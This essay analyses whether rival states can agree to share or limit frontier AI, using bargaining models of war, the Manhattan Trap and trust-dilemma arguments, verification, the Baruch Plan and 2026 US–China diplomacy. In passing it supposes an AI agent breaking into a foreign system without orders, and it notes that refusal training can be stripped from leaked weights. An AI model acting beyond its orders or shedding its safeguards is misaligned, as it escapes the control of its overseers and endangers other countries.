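Every scheme for sharing frontier AI requires the leading country to give up something it could keep, and its rivals to trust that it will go on doing so. The countries might fail to agree on a deal even if it would leave all of them better off than a race or a war. Political scientists have studied this kind of failure for decades, mostly to explain war.

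### Why countries fight when a deal would suit both

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why sensible governments go to war. Wars destroy lives and property, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting.

Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 each year, such as influence over world trade. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. The leading country would win with probability 0.7, and the damage would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. War is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year to the leader and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to its rival. Both would prefer any division that gives the leader between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

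Governments may miss this range because they disagree about who would win. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and the rival puts its own at 0.4, the leader will want at least 0.8 and the rival at least 0.3, a total of 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. They can't easily settle the disagreement by sharing information, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide the details of its weapons. AI makes such disagreements more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise.

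The other explanation, a commitment problem, applies even when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose everyone knows that better AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 0.95 next year and keep it there. War will then be worth 0.85 to the leader, so the leader will accept no less than that and the rival will get at most 0.15. The leader could even demand everything, since war would be worth less than nothing to the rival. For the rival, fighting now is worth 0.2 a year, so it may strike first.

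The leader could try to buy the rival off. The most it can credibly offer is everything this year and 0.15 a year afterwards. Over ten years the rival would get 2.35 from this offer and 2 from fighting, so it should accept. Over twenty years the figures are 3.85 and 4, and a rival that looks more than 17 years ahead will prefer war. If the rival expects the leader to take everything from next year on, it will prefer war if it looks more than five years ahead.

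Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for this kind of breakdown:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising country and its rival could each secure by fighting, B is the total value of everything they will ever divide, and δ is the weight they give to next year compared with this one. The left side measures how quickly power is shifting, and the right side measures what they save by staying at peace. If both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, the shift in the example is 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 a year and the saving is 0.2, so they fight. If the leader's chance rose only to 0.85, the shift would be 0.15 and a deal would be possible. A slow change is also less dangerous, because the leader can keep making concessions as it grows stronger. An intelligence explosion could make the shift both large and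 fast.

Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon stresses that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept. China might similarly fear American AI simply because it expects much worse terms in every later dispute, including over Taiwan, even if it doesn't believe the United States would ever bomb it.

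The leader can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own growth. In the example, it would do better to cap its chance of winning at just under 0.9 than to provoke a war. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that in a model where both sides know all the facts, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power. Demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes are examples of such bargains. Sharing AI, or agreeing to limit it, could be another, which a selfish leader might accept to avoid an attack. But a leader whose nuclear weapons already deter attacks on its data centres has less reason to offer anything.

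### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty limiting AI would hold. In Situational Awareness, he contrasts it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built some more would have gained little. Limits on AI would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which even a small secret programme could give a country an enormous advantage. If a few months' lead could be decisive, he thinks the temptation to cheat would be too great.

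He therefore wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead, ideally by about two years. That lead would let them pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their AI. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and others, and promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Nuclear powers made a similar offer when they helped other countries with civil nuclear energy in return for promises not to build bombs.

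He prefers democracies because they can correct their mistakes, not because he thinks they have the right values. He says he doesn't know what the right values are. A dictator with an obedient robot police force might never face a rebellion or a coup, so a mistake could last forever.

The plan's weakness is that Aschenbrenner would offer the deal when the leader is about to become strong enough to break it. His readers in Beijing would see this coming years earlier. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at the beginning. His best answer is that a rival that has clearly lost will accept even a doubtful promise because it has no better option. That may be right, but the dangerous period comes earlier, while the rival can still act to avoid losing.

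### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence, using the same premises as those who support it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive.

On these assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it might win the race itself. If the rival didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. A large project is hard to hide, so the rival would probably know about it. And if the rival thought it might win, the race would be so close that nobody would have the time for safety that Aschenbrenner wants. Good security could protect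 the lead by keeping spies from stealing the work, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman add that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, because rivals would otherwise keep up. But such fast progress would also leave the least time to learn how to control the AI. The few people in charge of it might also use it to end the democracy they had set out to protect.

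Whether these dangers are enough to stop a race depends on how governments rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma below to represent the view of people who favour racing. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead.

| What happens | Value to a country in the prisoner's dilemma | Value in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
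| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever the other does, while in the trust dilemma it wants to race only if it expects the other to race. Under one set of payoffs for the trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice as long as the other country is at least 11% likely to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

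In a less encouraging example from their paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about survival will then build the superintelligence unless it is more than 90% sure that China will hold back too. The trust a country needs, 11% or 90%, depends on how dangerous it thinks its own success would be. If the risks of war and dictatorship brought the total danger of racing to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure.

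*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the argument for racing in a different way. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back avoids a nuclear war, so it becomes more cautious as the expected damage grows. In the paper's model of an AI race, holding back doesn't prevent the disaster, because the rival carries on and takes the same risk. The severity of the disaster therefore doesn't affect when a country decides to go ahead. This seriously weakens the hope that fear alone will stop the race. But the result assumes that the rival will carry on anyway, and an agreement would be meant to change that.

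A country can also influence what its rival does. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of winning a race could start one. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will make an enormous effort anyway once it sees what AI can do. Katzke and Futerman make the better case against racing at full speed, though Aschenbrenner is more persuasive on why a country shouldn't stop alone. A country can take a middle course by guarding its model weights and keeping its advantage in chips while it negotiates limits. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that keeping a general technological advantage doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

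### A leader that can show restraint

Any deal requires rivals to believe that the leader won't use its strength against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made this easy.

Spending a lot of money to prove good intentions would not reassure rivals, because a government planning conquest would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked first. A public promise is somewhat better, since a president who broke it would lose trust. But voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country gained from it, and a government that dominated the world would hardly need foreigners' trust. A sincere president may also be succeeded by an insincere one, or be changed by absolute power.

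Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that a country can avoid by behaving well. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could destroy the chips. The penalty would have to be very large, because a country that came to rule the world might not mind losing some chips. More ambitiously, the United States could build AI that refused to help attack other countries, or weapons that worked only after an enemy had fired first. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse so reliably, and every later model would have to refuse as well.

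A rival can stay at peace without being certain that the leader will show restraint. Suppose the rival in the earlier example gets 0.3 a year if the leader behaves well and nothing if it doesn't, while fighting now is still worth 0.2. The rival will stay at peace as long as it thinks the chance of being crushed is less than one in three. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would want to use it. If the rival thinks each of these is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 34% and it attacks. If diplomacy lowers only the last figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to 29% and the rival stays at peace.

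That is a good argument for modest measures, such as regular talks, appointing officials with a record of caution, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that companies train their models to follow. These measures carry some risk, since a new American rule about AI superweapons might convince China that the United States was about to acquire them.

### Verification

Katzke and Futerman were optimistic that an agreement could be verified. They relied on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the economy doesn't depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman thought superintelligence would meet both conditions, because building it would take exceptionally large data centres and nobody would be using it yet. They accepted that better algorithms,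 or ways to spread training over many sites, could change this.

By late 2026, better algorithms had made it somewhat harder to detect a secret superintelligence project by its computing power. About 30,000 H100s, roughly 1.5% of the AI computing power in China, would have been enough to train most of the Claude models released that year. A secret project would need many more chips for experiments, but even ten times as many would be only 15%. The models that speed up AI research are also largely the same ones that customers use to write software, so a superintelligence project could look from the outside like a successful software company.

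Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets and so weaken the inspected country, a problem Andrew Coe and Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a training run is harmless may also learn how to copy it.

According to Patell and Guest, a country would have to show both that its known models couldn't or wouldn't help it crush others and that it had no secret models. The first is difficult because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse. The second might require tracking most of the country's AI chips. Special hardware could prove that chips had been used within agreed limits without revealing anything else, but its designers think it could take several years to develop. Until then, governments will find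 it easier to check limits on the number and location of chips than limits on how intelligent a model is.

### Something for the countries left out

Rivals and smaller countries have more reason to accept limits if they get something in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States use the benefits of AI as a bargaining tool, much as it used Marshall Plan aid to strengthen its alliances after the Second World War. It could offer other countries money, medicines, access to its models, or defences against biological weapons and hacking if they adopt safety rules or agree not to build the most dangerous AI.

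Growth could make such an offer more attractive than fighting. In the earlier example, the strengthened leader could promise its rival no more than 15% of what they divide, which was too little to prevent a war. If AI would double the total in peace but not if there were a war, the same 15% would be worth 0.3 a year, more than the 0.2 the rival would get from fighting. But the leader would have to keep its promise, and the rival would have to care more about being richer than about being weaker than the leader.

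*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Giving China access to an American model over the internet would share benefits but not power, because the United States could withdraw it. China would probably want much more before it gave up its own frontier AI, such as a say in how the United States used the most advanced models. The essay suggests starting with small, reversible steps. For instance, China might pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again if the United States broke its word. The essay acknowledges that the ordinary ways of making promises believable may stop working as one country approaches a decisive advantage.

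The countries that supply the chip industry would have considerable leverage over the United States in a close AI race, so they don't have to rely on American generosity. If TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands stopped deliveries, existing data centres would keep running, but the supply of new computing power would run out. Capacity has recently doubled about every nine months. At that pace, a nine-month stoppage would leave the leader with about half the compute it would otherwise have had.

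This leverage would be hard to use because the suppliers would have to act together and Taiwan relies on American protection against China. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States give Taiwan more protection and money to secure its supply of chips, which would reward one supplier and do nothing for other outsiders. The leverage would also end once AI can design and run a replacement for the foreign factories, so middle powers that want a permanent share of control should ask for it before then.

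### Checks at home and the right moment

A president who needs other people's consent to attack is less frightening to foreigners and less able to use AI against citizens. American law is a weaker check than it looks. Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking it. The War Powers Resolution gives them up to 60 days before they must stop fighting, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over in an hour. Patell and Guest note that one reform bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week, so a quick attack by machines might escape it. For the most sensitive secret operations, a president can also limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders.

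Closing these gaps would protect Americans even if it did not reassure Chinese leaders. China would find it harder to offer similar reassurance. Xi Jinping could make the same promise as an American president, but no Chinese court or legislature could hold him to it.

Governments have to reach an agreement while each side can still hurt the other, but if they try too early, few will believe the danger justifies inspections. The period in between may be short, and it probably begins when governments start to take superintelligence seriously, which is also when they are most tempted to race.

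### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar choice after the Second World War. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a United Nations commission with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new UN authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of production, from uranium mines to processing plants, and its inspectors could go wherever they needed to. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

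Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order: countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then agree on controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of the year, the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement.

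Each side was asking the other to give up power first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the United States still had its bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would still have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its only advantage over the much larger Soviet army before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb.

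Most of the other conditions for sharing were missing too. Inspectors would have learned the locations of Soviet factories that American bombers might one day attack. The plan offered the Soviet Union help with peaceful atomic energy, but nothing that could replace a bomb. Britain and Canada had worked on the American project but could not force a compromise. The United States also made its restraint harder to believe in when it tested two more atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, and when Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain in August. The most important missing condition was uncertainty about who would win the race, since everyone already knew that the United States had won it.

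A better plan might also have failed, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb and may not have accepted any arrangement that kept him from having one. Still, the episode is a warning against Aschenbrenner's plan for the winner to make its offer after it has won. AI negotiators have an advantage over Baruch because the United States and China both already have advanced programmes, which they could limit in matching steps. But a copied model is much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

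### Promises and duties in late 2026

The diplomacy of 2026 produced a lot of agreement about principles. The table separates the main measures by whether anyone has to obey them.

| Measure | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Voluntary |
| US-China talks, September | A channel for discussing AI safety | Political promise |
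| US-China talks, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Spoken understanding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese-backed body for cooperation and wider access | No duty to share models in China's proposal |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Regular discussion among all member states | None |
| US chip rule, November | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Binding under US law |

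President Trump and the companies signed the accord on 29 September. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the accord is not limited to systems more capable than people. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Good auditors could make it harder for executives to misuse AI secretly. But the companies made these commitments to their own government, so foreigners gain no right to see the audit results or to object. The commitments also do not restrain the president, who has already shown that he can decide in practice who gets a new model.

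Trump and Xi agreed at their September meeting to create an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent broke into a foreign computer system without orders. It would also give each government a regular chance to judge the other's intentions, which Patell and Guest consider useful even when neither can verify what the other says.

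Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's account of their understanding. Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements after the talks, although China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that a general switches the system on at the start of the day. Even a strict version would do little to prevent domination, because a human could still order a first strike.

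China has presented itself as the champion of sharing. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials describe AI as an international public good. In *Ai for the common good*, published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) welcomes Xi Jinping's call for AI that helps poorer countries develop their own technology. Paraná suggests that public or international bodies could support computing centres, data sets and general-purpose models without abolishing private companies.

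China's offer has some substance, because its companies already publish the best open-weight models. The offer also serves China's interests, since a country that is behind loses little by asking the leader to share, and wider use of Chinese models increases the country's influence. China would show its commitment if it accepted inspections of its own data centres, or went on sharing after it had taken the lead.

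The United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. Countries with no frontier AI can take part in the dialogue, which few other forums allow. But it covers only non-military uses and can't require governments or companies to do anything. It could still help countries agree on what they want before they bargain with the United States or China.

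The American chip rule, the only binding measure in the table, restricts access. A government can impose such a rule alone, under its own law, whereas a duty to share or to hold back needs the consent of those it would restrain. The chip rule could preserve the American lead that Aschenbrenner considers essential for safety, but it could also persuade Chinese leaders that their position will weaken over time, which in Fearon's model is a reason to act early.

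Most of the conditions for sharing are still missing. No government has accepted foreign inspections of its frontier AI or put its chips under someone else's control, and the middle powers haven't used their hold over the chip supply to demand a share in decisions. The timing is more favourable than any other condition, because both superpowers can still hurt each other and neither has a decisive advantage. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, the superpowers may have only about a year to act while this is true. Any agreement they reached in that time would probably have to be narrow, such as advance notice of very large training runs or a shared definition of when AI is doing its own research. It would still give each government something specific to check.
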